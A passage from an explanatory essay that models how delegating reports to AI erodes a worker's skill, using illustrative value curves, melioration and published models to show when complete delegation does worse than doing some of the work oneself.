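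A similar problem arises in firms. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues that firms cannot tell from output which uses of AI will do harm later, because all of them raise productivity in the short run. It supports regular tests of what staff can do without AI. Such a test would show the analyst that the value of her own reports had fallen from 60 to 40. That is useful, but on its own it could make the AI look more necessary than before. She would also need to know that delegated reports were once worth 100 and that her lack of practice explains the fall.

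### Whether any single choice was wrong

The analyst chose correctly for each report considered on its own, since every week she took the option that was worth more. But each choice also affects the next 20 reports, and the size of that effect depends on who writes them.

Whether her first handover is a good choice depends on whether she goes on to delegate the rest. The handover gains her 40. If she writes the next 20 reports herself, each is worth 1 less than it would have been without the handover, so she loses 20 and comes out 20 ahead. If she delegates those 20 as well, each is worth 2.5 less than if she had written the first one herself, so she loses 50 and comes out 10 behind.

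She therefore has to distinguish the return to one task from the return to a policy, a rule she follows over many tasks, such as delegating every third report. The return to one task is v_S or v_A at her present share, so the first report she delegates is worth 100 and one she writes herself is worth 60. The return to a policy is V at the share the policy maintains, so always delegating is worth 50 and never delegating is worth 60. Both comparisons are correct, but she can use only the second to predict what she will get if she goes on as she is.

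*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) finds the same reversal in a model of workers whose skill depends on how much AI assistance they have. More assistance raises productivity at any fixed level of skill, but it also changes that skill, so productivity can fall in the long run. The paper likens this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. In the analyst's case, the groups are the rows of the first table. Delegated work is worth more in every row, but someone who always delegates gets the 50 in the bottom row, which is less than the 60 that someone who never delegates gets in the top row.

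A game on LibreTexts makes the difference easy to see. The player has ten minutes to make as many choices as possible between two buttons, and must wait after each choice. The wait is always two seconds shorter for one button than for the other, but using the faster button lengthens later waits on both. A player who uses only the slower button makes 144 choices, and one who uses only the faster button makes 103. Suppose a player who has settled on the slower button, with its four-second waits, switches to the faster one for five choices in a row. None of those five waits is longer than four seconds, but her waits are longer when she switches back, and she finishes with 142 choices instead of 144.

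The analyst can see the problem without revising any of her weekly estimates. Like the guest in Heyman's brandy example, she only has to compare whole sets of decisions instead of single ones. The criticism relies on her own valuations, the 50 and the 60, rather than on an outsider's view that people ought to write their own reports. Herrnstein and Prelec argue that choices like hers can be predictably worse than others by the person's own preferences.

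## When complete delegation is worse than a mixture

In the worked example, the analyst's own reports and her delegated ones both lose value as she delegates more. There is fairly good evidence that people's own work loses value without practice, but much less evidence that delegated work loses value as they delegate more. The result depends on this less supported assumption, because if only the analyst's own work lost value, a mixture could never be her best policy.

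### Why a loss of skill is not enough

Suppose that all the tasks are alike, that v_A is the same at every delegation share, and that v_S never rises as p rises. The average value at a share p is

V(p) = (1 − p) × v_S(p) + p × v_A

Since v_S never rises with p, v_S(p) is at most v_S(0), and therefore

V(p) ≤ (1 − p) × v_S(0) + p × v_A

The right-hand side is a weighted average of two fixed numbers, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. The analyst can get the larger number in full by never delegating if it is v_S(0), or by delegating everything if it is v_A. A mixture can therefore at best match the better of these two extremes.

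For example, let v_S be 60 − 20p as before, but let a delegated report always be worth 100. The average then rises from 60 when she delegates nothing to 75 when she delegates half her reports and 100 when she delegates all of them. A report she wrote herself would by then be worth only 40, but she no longer writes any, so this doesn't lower the average.

The diner who chose between caviar and hamburger also had one option of constant value. A mixture was best for her because caviar is at its best when she seldom eats it, whereas a skill is at its best when a person uses it all the time, which would mean never using the AI. Prelec (1982), in *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function*, describes an experiment that resembles the diner's choice. One option has a 3% chance of paying on every trial. The other has a 2% chance on each trial of setting up a reward,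 which then waits until the person next chooses that option. The best policy is to choose the steady option twelve times and then the other once, which brings 4.55 rewards per 100 trials, compared with 3 for the steady option alone. Like caviar, the second option recovers while the person is choosing something else.

Melioration also does less harm in this limiting case. An analyst in full practice compares v_S(0) with v_A, which are the average values she would get from never delegating and from always delegating, so she starts in the right direction. She can still go wrong if something else makes her delegate for a while. Suppose a delegated report is always worth 50 and her own is worth 60 − 20p. She would not choose the AI while in full practice. But if a busy season forces her to delegate 11 of her last 20 reports, her own are worth only 49, so she keeps delegating and ends with 50 per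 report instead of 60.

The two lines in this example cross at a share of one half, but that matching point is unstable. The main version of Huang and Vishnoi's model likewise has only two stable outcomes, no delegation and complete delegation.

Evidence that people lose skill when they use AI is therefore not enough to show that they should divide the work with it. The same evidence is compatible with doing all the work themselves or delegating all of it. At least three other things could support a mixture: a fall in the value of delegated work, damage to something that both delegated work and people's own work depend on, and differences between tasks.

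### When delegated work loses value faster than own work

Let both values fall in straight lines:

v_S = b − cp

v_A = a − ep

While the analyst is in full practice, her own report is worth b and a delegated one is worth a. Between no delegation and complete delegation, her own reports lose c and the delegated ones lose e. Let g = a − b, the AI's lead while she is in full practice. The average value is then

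V = (1 − p)(b − cp) + p(a − ep) = b + (g − c)p − (e − c)p²

and its slope is (g − c) − 2(e − c)p.

For a mixture to be best, some delegation has to be better than none, so the slope must be positive at p = 0, which means g > c. Complete delegation also has to be worse than delegating slightly less, so the slope must be negative at p = 1, where it equals g + c − 2e. This is negative if e > (g + c)/2.

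A meliorator goes all the way to complete delegation if the AI is ahead at every share. Its lead is g − (e − c)p, a straight line that starts at g and ends at g + c − e. Both ends are positive if e < g + c. Put together, the AI always wins the comparison and a mixture is nevertheless best when

g > c and (g + c)/2 < e < g + c

Since g is greater than c, their midpoint, (g + c)/2, is also greater than c, and e must be greater than the midpoint. With straight lines, the argument for a mixture therefore requires delegated work to lose value faster than own work. This condition is hard to meet, since the evidence on novices and experts suggests the opposite.

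In the main example, g is 40 and c is 20, so e must be between 30 and 60. The next table changes only e.

| Loss in delegated work (e) | AI's lead at complete delegation | Best delegation share | Best average | Average at complete delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 30 | 30 | 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 65 | 60 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.33 | 63.3 | 50 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.25 | 62.5 | 40 |

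If e is between 30 and 40, an analyst who delegates everything does worse than she could with a mixture, but still better than if she had never used the AI. Above 40, she does worse than if she had never used it. Above 60, the lines cross and she stops short of complete delegation, but she still does worse than she would have without the AI. For example, when e is 80, she settles at delegating two thirds of her work and averages 46.7.

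A published model makes it easier to see which kinds of work might meet the condition. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, divide the value of AI-assisted work into a part α that does not depend on the worker's skill and a part that is β times her skill. They subtract a third term, γ, which grows with use because people hand over the easiest tasks first. In the long run her skill settles at S(1 − p), where S is her full potential and p is how intensively she uses the AI. Read as a delegation share, this gives

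v_S = S(1 − p)

v_A = α + βS(1 − p) − γp

The paper's formula for long-run productivity is the average of the two, weighted by the share. If γ is zero, the inequalities above require α to lie between (2 − β)S and βS for a mixture to be best. This is possible only if β is greater than 1, which means that a unit of skill must be worth more when the worker directs an AI than when she works alone.

Caosun and Aral use client strategy as an example of work with a high β, because a veteran consultant knows which questions to ask. Their example of low-β work is drafting reports from a template, where a senior partner gets only slightly more from the AI than a first-year associate does. If the analyst's weekly report follows a template, she is probably right to hand it over for good. However, the economists chose both examples by judgement and did not estimate β for either.

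When γ is above zero, a mixture can be best even if β is less than 1. In that case, v_A falls because the tasks still to be handed over suit the AI less well, and the worker's loss of skill contributes little to the fall.

### When delegation damages something both options need

The analyst uses her understanding of the company's figures both when she writes a report and when she checks one that the AI wrote. If delegating weakens that understanding, every later report suffers, whoever writes it. Consider another illustrative example:

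v_S = 80 − 10p − 30p²

v_A = 100 − 30p²

The term 30p² is the shared loss, and 10p is an additional loss, such as slower drafting, that affects only the reports she writes herself.

| Delegation share (p) | Own-work value (v_S) | Delegated-work value (v_A) | The AI's lead | Average value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 75.6 | 98.1 | 22.5 | 81.25 |
| 0.5 | 67.5 | 92.5 | 25 | 80 |
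| 0.75 | 55.6 | 83.1 | 27.5 | 76.25 |
| 1 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 70 |

The average is 80 + 10p − 20p², where p is the delegated share. It peaks at 81.25 when p is 0.25, compared with 70 under complete delegation. Own work loses value faster than delegated work at every share, so the straight-line condition does not apply to curves.

A mixture is best here because the shared loss grows faster than delegation does. Without that loss, V would be 80 + 10p + 10p², and the analyst should delegate everything, as the limiting result implies. The shared loss subtracts 30p² from that average, so the first quarter of her delegation lowers every report by about 2 points and the last quarter by about 13. If the loss were 30p instead, in proportion to delegation, V would still be 70 under complete delegation, but the best policy would be to delegate nothing. A shared loss therefore supports a mixture only if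 a little practice preserves most of what matters, and nobody has measured whether it does.

The comparison between single reports is also more misleading than in the main example. There the AI's lead shrank from 40 to 10, which might have made the analyst wonder. Here it grows from 20 to 30, because the loss shared by both options cancels out, leaving only the loss specific to her own work, so she has a stronger reason to delegate each time she checks. Partial foresight also helps less, because she has to count more than half of the internality before she keeps any reports, compared with more than a fifth in the main example.

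Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting company whose staff came to rely on automation. Reliance made them complacent. They became less aware of what they were doing, did less to maintain their competence, and assessed the output less well. Lower awareness affects both options, while lower competence mainly affects a person's own work and weaker assessment mainly affects delegated work. Workers and managers could both fail to acknowledge the erosion. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, the company later removed its fixed-asset accounting software during a reorganisation, the accountants could not do the task without it, and clients had serious problems. The case shows that all these losses can occur together in one workplace, but not how fast they grow with the share of work delegated.

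A skill can also be valuable to someone who no longer uses it. Suppose the AI is unavailable one week in a hundred, and a delegated report is worth 100 otherwise. An analyst who has delegated everything for years cannot produce the report when the AI fails, which costs the firm 500. Her average is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 500, or 94. If she could keep her own reports at a value of 60 by writing one in twenty herself, her average would be about 97.6, even though she would lose roughly 40 each time she practised. These numbers are illustrative too, and they favour a mixture because a little practice prevents a very large loss in this example.

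A second AI service might be cheaper insurance than practice, if the two do not fail together. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the providers identified no common cause, so the failures may have been a coincidence or may have come from a shared dependency. An interruption of a few hours hardly matters for a weekly report, but it matters more for work that cannot wait. A permanent withdrawal like the one at the accounting company matters for both.

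The shared resource may also belong to many people. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models decisions that need both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. An investor, for example, has to understand what bonds and shares are and how much risk she can bear. When people make the effort to learn about their own case, they also add a little to what their community knows. AI advice tailored to the individual replaces that effort, so the community's knowledge shrinks. Every decision depends on that knowledge, so decisions made with AI advice get worse too.

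Most of this harm falls on other people, so it is an externality. Even a person who fully accounted for her internality would delegate more than is best for the community. Acemoglu and colleagues see a sign that something like this is happening on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, which has become less active as people take their questions to AI.

### When some tasks are harder than others

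So far every task has been alike. Most jobs combine easy and difficult tasks, and doing the easy ones may keep a person able to do the difficult ones. Suppose 80% of the analyst's tasks are routine. On a routine task, the AI's work is worth 10 and hers is worth 8, however much she practises. The other 20% are hard. On a hard task, the AI's work is worth 11 and hers is worth 20 − 15p², where p is now the share of all her tasks that she delegates.

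If she delegates nothing, she averages 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 20 = 10.4. The AI is better at each routine task, so she delegates those first.

| Share of all tasks delegated (p) | Tasks delegated | Her value on a hard task | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20 | 10.4 |
| 0.33 | 5 in 12 routine tasks | 18.3 | 10.73 |
| 0.6 | 3 in 4 routine tasks | 14.6 | 10.52 |
| 0.8 | all routine tasks | 10.4 | 10.08 |
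| 1 | everything | 5 | 10.2 |

Once she has delegated all the routine work, her own work on a hard task is worth only 10.4, less than the AI's 11, so she delegates the hard tasks too. This last step raises her average from 10.08 to 10.2, which is still below the 10.4 she had before she used the AI. The best policy is to delegate a third of all tasks, all of them routine, and to keep doing seven of every twelve routine tasks herself, even though the AI is better at each of them.

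In this example, neither the AI's work nor the analyst's routine work loses value. A mixture is best because she and the AI are good at different things. If her skill at hard tasks did not depend on routine practice, she could delegate all the routine work, keep the hard tasks and average 12. Melioration would lead her to this split without foresight. So the result depends on whether she needs routine practice to stay good at hard tasks.

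The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that complete delegation is often worse than a mixture. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts her argument, automation leaves people with the hardest tasks and, through disuse, erodes the skills those tasks require. It also leaves them to monitor the automation, which people do poorly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the point to AI agents. People who step in only for unusual cases and critical failures lack the situational awareness they would have gained from routine work. In many fields, people also become experts by repeating narrow tasks, which organisations are likely to hand to AI first.

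Both works argue from general considerations, and neither measures how much an hour of routine work improves performance on a hard case. The amount surely differs between jobs. An analyst who compiles the monthly sales figures gets to know them, so she may spot a month that looks wrong. Formatting the same figures for a slide probably teaches her nothing, so she can delegate it without harming her other work.

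### How a better AI changes the result

In this version of the main example, the quality of the AI can vary. Own-work value is still 60 − 20p, and a delegated report is worth a − 50p, where a is the value of a delegated report while the analyst is in full practice. In the worked example, a was 100.

| AI quality (a) | Share a meliorator settles at | Her average | Best share | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
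| 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 75 | 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 60 |
| 90 | 1 | 40 | 0.17 | 60.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 0.33 | 63.3 |
| 110 | 1 | 60 | 0.5 | 67.5 |
| 120 | 1 | 70 | 0.67 | 73.3 |
| 140 | 1 | 90 | 1 | 90 |

When a is below 60 she never delegates, and she is right not to. Between 60 and 90 there is a matching point at p = (a − 60)/30. A better AI raises this p, so she practises less, and both kinds of report are worth less than at the old matching point. Her average falls by 2 for every 3 points the AI improves. At 90 she delegates everything and averages 40, which is 20 less than when the AI was too poor to use.

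From there on, each point of AI quality adds a full point to her average, because she has no practice left to lose. When a reaches 110, her average is back to the 60 she started with. A mixture remains better until a reaches 140, but its advantage shrinks from about 21 points at 90 to 7.5 at 110 and 3.3 at 120. At 140 and above, there is no primrose path, because melioration leads to complete delegation and that is also the best policy.

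The threshold of 140 follows from a general condition. At complete delegation, the analyst who keeps one more report gives up the AI's remaining lead, g + c − e, and her practice gains her e in total on later reports. If e is greater than c, complete delegation is best when the lead is at least as large as the gain:

g + c − e ≥ e, or g ≥ 2e − c

In the main example, this means the AI must be at least 80 better than she is in full practice, so its quality must be at least 140. If e is no greater than c, only the two extremes can be best, and complete delegation is best when g ≥ e. The limiting result is the special case e = 0, where the AI only needs to match what she can do in full practice.

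*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* proves that a related pattern occurs in a model where workers move up and down between skill levels. Workers choose their effort with only current results in mind, and a better AI lets them reach the same output with less effort. Because effort raises their skill, a better AI leaves more of them at the lower levels. Over some ranges of AI quality, long-run productivity rises and then falls as the AI improves. Once the AI is so good that nobody makes any effort, every further improvement raises productivity, because there is no effort left to lose. The proof of a decline requires skills that fade fast enough, and the model predicts hardly any decline for foundational skills, which barely fade.

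Caosun and Aral find a similar middle range even for a decision-maker who foresees the loss of skill but discounts the future. In their example, a fully skilled worker produces 1 without AI. If the AI adds the same amount at every skill level, workers start using it when α passes 0.75, but they end up producing less than they did without it until α passes 1.25.

### Whether rapid progress makes the problem temporary

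An optimist could reply that AI systems are improving quickly, so the analyst may pass through the bad range before it does her much harm. If a increased by 25 points a year, her average would be below 60 for two years, and after a little more than three years complete delegation would be her best policy. If she had stayed in practice, she would then have kept a skill she no longer needed for this work. Progress can also lower e, for example if the AI makes fewer mistakes or checks its own totals. In the main example, cutting e from 50 to 30 would make complete delegation best even if a stayed the same.

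The two-task example also supports the reply. There, complete delegation becomes best once the AI's work on hard tasks is worth about 13.7, far below the 20 that the analyst achieves in full practice. To stay that good, she has to do routine work that the AI does better. Above 13.7, her advantage on hard tasks, which are one task in five, no longer makes up for the value lost on routine work. So it would be a mistake to keep people in practice until an AI can match the best of them.

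For a single task on which AI steadily improves, the reply seems right. It is less secure over a whole working life, because people move on to other tasks. When the AI has passed 140 on weekly reports, the analyst may be spending her time on acquisitions, where its quality is still 90. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* divides the work that remains for people into judging what to aim for and checking what the AI produces. It finds no obvious reason for delegation to erode judgement, but predicts that the ability to check will fade without practice. If so, progress moves people towards work in which they are especially exposed to the same loss. How much this matters depends on whether new tasks enter the bad range as fast as old ones leave it. Faster progress also shortens the time each task spends in that range, so it does not necessarily make things worse.

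Progress may also raise e, because the mistakes a good system still makes may be visible only to someone who has kept in practice, whereas anyone can see a poor system's mistakes. Under the condition above, a must rise by two points for each point that e rises. If e rose from 50 to 60, the AI would have to reach 160 instead of 140. There is no strong reason to expect e to rise overall, since mistakes also become rarer, which lowers e, but a forecast based only on the average quality of the AI's work would miss any change in e.

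*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* also considers an AI that sometimes fails completely. It shows that productivity can fall when the AI gets better at what it does but fails just as often, because people respond to the better output by making less effort and then have less to fall back on when the AI fails. Such an improvement would raise a, but it would not protect the analyst in the week when the AI is unavailable.

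Acemoglu and colleagues reach the least reassuring conclusion. In their model, welfare is generally highest when AI's personal advice is of intermediate accuracy, and when the advice is very accurate, the harm to general knowledge is likely to outweigh the benefit. If people readily cut back their effort to learn, general knowledge disappears in the long run once accuracy passes a threshold. Their model has no equivalent of 140, because its AI supplies only one of the two kinds of knowledge that a decision needs. The conclusion therefore depends on the premise that general knowledge has to come from people. When they let AI systems generate some of it, a collapse no longer destroys all general knowledge, and they have to assume that the AI-generated part is an imperfect substitute for human learning. An AI that could discover all of the general knowledge itself would remove the problem.

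An analyst who already delegates everything cannot tell from her weekly comparisons whether a mixture would be better. With the AI at 100, a delegated report is worth 50 and her own is worth 40. With the AI at 140, they are worth 90 and 40. The AI leads by 10 points in the first case and 50 in the second, but complete delegation is best only if that lead is at least as large as the 50 points that delegated reports have lost through her lack of practice. She cannot see that loss in a weekly comparison.

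## How slowly fading skill hides the loss and makes return costly

The value curves show a report's value once the analyst has kept her delegation share constant long enough for her skill to settle. But skill may take months to fade, so after she changes how much she delegates, her results still reflect her earlier practice. An analyst who stops writing can benefit from that practice for more than a year, while one who starts again has to work for months with the little skill she has left.

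### A running average in place of the window

Let K be a running average of the analyst's past delegation, from 0 to 1, and let the values in the main example depend on K instead of p:

v_S = 60 − 20K

v_A = 100 − 50K

The delegation share p is now the share of reports she hands over at present. K moves towards it at a rate δ (delta):

dK/dt = δ × (p − K)

The left-hand side is the speed at which K changes, which is highest when her present habit differs most from her past one. If she keeps p constant, the gap between K and p halves every 0.693/δ months. The calculations below use a half-life of six months, which makes δ about 0.116 per month. Like the other numbers, the six months are illustrative.

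K does the same job as the averaging window, but older reports lose their weight gradually. A window of 20 reports gives each a twentieth of the weight and ignores anything earlier, while the running average gives the latest report the most weight and older ones less and less. The effects of one handover add up to 1 in both cases, whether they are a twentieth for each of 20 reports or are largest at first and then fade. So in the long run, delegating one report in three still averages 63.3, and complete delegation still ends at 50.

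Only the timing differs. Reports in a window of 20 weekly reports are about ten weeks old on average, which corresponds to a half-life of about seven weeks. A six-month half-life corresponds to a window of about 75 weekly reports.

### More than a year of good results

Suppose that an analyst in full practice hands over every report from today. After t months, K is 1 − h, where h = 2^(−t/6) is the fraction of the adjustment still to come. It is 1 today, a half after six months and a quarter after a year. Each report is then worth

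100 − 50(1 − h) = 50 + 50h

On the same day, a colleague with the same skill starts to delegate one report in three. Her K rises only towards a third, and her average is 63.3 + 10h. Her average starts at 73.3 because she also benefits at first from her earlier practice.

| Months since the change | Delegating everything | Delegating one in three | Never delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 73.3 | 60 |
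| 6 | 75 | 68.3 | 60 |
| 12 | 62.5 | 65.8 | 60 |
| 18 | 56.3 | 64.6 | 60 |
| 24 | 53.1 | 64.0 | 60 |
| Long run | 50 | 63.3 | 60 |

The analyst and her colleague do equally well when 50 + 50h = 63.3 + 10h, or h = 1/3, which she reaches after 6 × log₂3, or about 9.5, months. After about 14 months, h is 1/5 and her reports fall to 60, the value for someone who never delegates.

The analyst's running total stays ahead for longer because of her early gains. It falls below her colleague's after about two years, and below that of someone who never delegates after about three and a half. In the first year, the analyst averages 77, her colleague 69 and the person who never delegates 60, so a manager comparing them at the end of that year would reasonably advise everyone to copy the analyst. In the second year, she averages 57 and her colleague 65.

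Testing the analyst without AI would give an earlier warning. After six months a delegated report is still worth 75, but one she wrote herself would be worth 50, down from 60. Di Santi and Florida propose measuring the rate of change in unaided performance, which here is about −1.7 points a month. They call it an "automation trap" when joint results are strong but the person depends heavily on the AI and this rate is negative. Here the test understates the damage, because delegated reports have lost 25 points over the same six months.

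Experiments suggest that people handle an internality worse when it acts slowly. Herrnstein and colleagues ran two versions of one of their money games. Payoffs depended on the last 3 choices (about 15 seconds of play) in one version and the last 10 (about 50 seconds) in the other. On a scale from 0 for perfect maximizing to 1 for perfect melioration, players averaged 0.46 with the shorter window and 0.85 with the longer one.

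In a second game, a window of 20 choices instead of 6 also moved players away from maximizing, though less strongly. Players also differed more from one another, and some split their choices about evenly, so confusion may explain part of the shift. In a third game, the long window did no extra harm to players who had already played the short version. All these games lasted about an hour at most, and whether people cope even worse with a delay of months remains untested.

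### The way back

Now take an analyst who has delegated everything for years, so that K is 1, and who decides to write two reports in three herself. Her average after t months is

63.3 − 20h

It drops at once from 50 to 43.3, because her own reports are worth only 40. It is back at 50 when 20h = 13.3, so h is 2/3 and t is about 3.5 months. By then she has collected less than if she had carried on delegating, and she needs the later gains to make up the difference. Her total catches up when

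13.3 × t = 20 × (1 − h)/δ

The left-hand side is what she would have gained over t months if her skill had returned immediately, and the right-hand side is what she has lost because it returned slowly. The two are equal after about 7.6 months. After that she stays ahead, and her advantage approaches 13.3 points per report.

Her accumulated loss is smaller than the timing suggests. At one report a week, it never exceeds about 47 points, less than the value of a single delegated report. A person who knew these numbers and expected to stay in the job for another year would accept that loss without much hesitation. Someone who judges by results would find it harder to accept, because the results are worse for three and a half months.

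The weekly comparison also favours delegation more as she recovers. When she starts, a delegated report beats one of her own by 10 points. As K falls towards a third, both kinds of report improve, but delegated ones improve more, and the gap grows to 30 points. Each report she writes herself therefore seems to sacrifice more points than the last. Temptation grows in the same way in Herrnstein and Prelec's account of addiction.

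All four periods are proportional to the half-life:

| Half-life of skill | Delegating everything beats one in three for | It beats never delegating for | On the way back, results are worse for | The loss is repaid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.6 months | 2.3 months | 0.6 months | 1.3 months |
| 6 months | 9.5 months | 14 months | 3.5 months | 7.6 months |
| 2 years | 38 months | 56 months | 14 months | 30 months |

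If a skill fades within weeks, a person soon notices the decline and can try doing the work herself for a quiet month. If the skill has a two-year half-life, the same test would mean more than a year of worse results. Herrnstein and colleagues make the same point about spending evenings at the office, where one evening does little harm but a short change of behaviour may not undo the effect of many evenings.

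The equation assumes that skill returns as fast as it faded. People often relearn something faster than they first learned it, which would make the return easier. If recovery were twice as fast, the analyst's results would be worse for less than two months, and she would have made up the loss in under four. A trainee who never had the skill has nothing to relearn, so it would probably take her longer.

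### Matching points that hold and matching points that tip

In the main example, the AI is the better option at every value of K, so melioration always leads to complete delegation. If the value curves cross, the outcome may depend on where a person starts.

If delegated work in the main example lost 80 points instead of 50, the lines would cross at a stable matching point, K = 2/3. Suppose a hectic month raises K to 0.75. Her own report is then worth 45 and a delegated one 40, so she writes more and K falls back. If K drops to 0.6, the values are 48 and 52, so she delegates more and K rises.

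The next example, also illustrative, has an unstable one:

v_S = 80 − 60K

v_A = 50

Both options are worth 50 at K = 0.5. At 0.45 her own report is worth 53, so she writes, gets more practice and moves towards doing everything herself. At 0.55 it is worth 47, so she delegates, gets less practice and moves towards complete delegation. The matching point is therefore a threshold, and melioration leads away from it in both directions. She ends up with 80 per report if she does everything herself and 50 if she delegates everything. Because v_A is constant, no mixture of the two could beat 80.

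If the values of delegated work and of people's own work both fall in a straight line as skill fades, the point where they are equal is stable if delegated work loses value faster, and a tipping point if own work does. Evidence that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts suggests that own work loses value faster. So where people's own work is better at first but the AI overtakes it as they lose practice, a tipping point is more likely than a lasting mix of the two.

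### What pushes a person over the threshold

A meliorator in full practice would not delegate at all in this example, because her own report is worth 80. Something else has to start her off. Suppose she is so busy that she delegates every report for a while, and then has time to write again:

| Length of the busy spell | K at the end | Value of her own report | What she does next |
|---|---|---|---|
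| 1 month | 0.11 | 73 | Writes |
| 3 months | 0.29 | 62 | Writes |
| 6 months | 0.50 | 50 | Indifferent |
| 9 months | 0.65 | 41 | Delegates |

Slow fading protects her here, because K changes little during a short interruption. If the skill had a half-life of one month, a busy spell of a little over a month would be enough. But slow fading also lets the effects of separate spells accumulate. Suppose she has busy spells of three months, with three months of writing between them. K reaches 0.29 by the end of the first spell, 0.44 by the end of the second and 0.51 by the end of the third. The spells are equally long, so she would have little reason to see the last one as different.

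If she turns back soon after crossing, she loses little. After the nine-month spell, she would have to write everything herself for about two months before her own reports were again worth more than 50. After years of complete delegation, her own reports are worth 20. If she then wrote everything herself, she would need six months to get back to 50 and nearly 14 months to make up the points she lost in the meantime. At the worst point she would be about 345 points behind, or seven delegated reports.

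Overestimating the AI can have the same effect as a busy spell. Suppose she believes that a delegated report is worth 60 when it is worth 50. After a busy spell of four months, K is 0.37 and her own report is worth 58. She ought to go back to writing, but by her own estimate she should carry on delegating. Two months later she crosses the threshold. Discovering her mistake after that no longer helps, because her own reports have become worth less than 50. Ma and colleagues' findings on trust in AI suggest that such errors are plausible.

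A real improvement in the AI also moves the threshold. If v_A rises from 50 to 56, the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.4, and someone who was safely on the side of writing may now be on the side of delegating. A trainee starts on the side of delegating because she has no practice. Her first reports are worth about 20, so if she goes by current results, she never begins to write.

### Huang and Vishnoi's model

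So far the analyst has switched completely to whichever option was better, and only her skill has changed gradually. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, habit and skill both change gradually and influence each other (their paper has also appeared as *The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation*). A learner has a skill θ (theta) from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect work, and a delegation share p, treated as the chance that she delegates the next task. The AI has a constant skill θ_a. The error on a task is the squared shortfall from perfection, which is (1 − θ)² for the learner's own work and (1 − θ_a)² for the AI's.

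The first equation describes skill:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

The first term in the square brackets represents learning, which is large when the learner does much of the work herself and still has much to learn. The second represents forgetting, which is large when she delegates a lot and has much skill to lose. Δ (capital delta) sets the strength of forgetting relative to learning. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows all change near those limits.

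The second equation describes delegation:

dp/dt = κ × p(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²]

The square brackets contain the learner's error minus the AI's. She delegates more while the AI's error is smaller than hers and less while it is larger, and κ (kappa) sets how fast she adjusts. This is melioration in continuous form, since the equation does not include her later skill. Huang and Vishnoi assume that she estimates both errors correctly. She learns and delegates to reduce the same error, so a conflict of aims cannot explain a bad result.

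The model has two stable outcomes. In one the learner has perfect skill and delegates nothing, and in the other she has no skill and delegates everything. Between them lies a saddle, a balance point at which neither skill nor delegation changes but which almost any disturbance upsets. The learner's skill there equals the AI's, and her delegation share is

(1 − θ_a) / (1 − θ_a + Δθ_a)

In the paper's standard setting, with θ_a = 0.5 and Δ = 2, this share is one third. Suppose two learners both start with a skill of 0.5, and one delegates 30% of her tasks while the other delegates 37%. The AI is exactly as good as they are, so neither has a reason to change her habit at first. The first learner gains slightly more skill from practice than she loses by delegating, so she becomes better than the AI, delegates less, practises more and ends with perfect skill. The second loses slightly more than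 she gains, so she falls below the AI, delegates more and ends with no skill.

A curve through the saddle divides the starting points into two basins, each leading to a different outcome. The curve rises from no skill and no delegation to full skill and complete delegation, so the threshold share of delegated tasks is higher for a more skilled learner. In the standard setting, a learner with a skill of 0.2 ends at complete delegation if she starts by delegating more than about 7% of her tasks. The threshold depends on both skill and habit, rather than on skill (K) alone as it did for the analyst who switched at once, because a habit takes time to change even after the learner has become better than the AI.

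Forgetting produces the two outcomes and the trap only if lower skill leads the learner to delegate more, which lowers her skill further. If she kept her delegation share fixed, her skill would settle at the same level wherever it started. For a share of one third in the standard setting, that level would be 0.5.

Faster forgetting lowers the threshold for all learners. Faster adjustment of habits lowers it for learners who are worse than the AI and raises it for those who are better, because both groups move more quickly towards whichever option is currently better.

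### Why a better AI catches more people and harms each of them less

Huang and Vishnoi prove that a more skilled AI lowers the whole curve. For any imperfect learner who delegates at least a little, some level of AI skill puts her in the basin of complete delegation. They conclude that no learner is inherently safe as AI improves.

How much this matters depends on how much error complete delegation leaves in the long run. A learner who delegates completely ends up with the AI's error, (1 − θ_a)², while one who never delegates ends up with none. The next table applies the paper's formulas with Δ = 2.

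| AI skill (θ_a) | Delegation share at the saddle | Long-run error with complete delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.0025 |

As the AI gets better, the trap of complete delegation catches more learners but harms their work less. At an AI skill of 0.95, hardly anyone who starts out worse than the AI escapes it, but their work is nearly perfect. They still lose their own skill, which would matter if the AI became unavailable.

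The proof that early gains turn into later losses starts from the moment when an identical learner without AI becomes better than the AI. From then on, all of the assisted learner's work is worse than her counterpart's. She does her own tasks less well because she has practised less, and the delegated tasks are worse because the AI is now less skilled than her counterpart. The argument applies in both basins, but a fixed loss remains only in the basin of complete delegation. A learner heading for perfect skill never catches up either, though the gap shrinks towards zero.

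The period of gains can be long when the AI is good. In one of the paper's examples, when AI skill reaches roughly 0.78, the time at which the assisted learner permanently falls behind the unaided learner jumps from about 1.5 to about 4 units of model time. At that skill level, she can fall behind, regain the lead as she delegates more, and lose it again when the unaided learner overtakes the AI.

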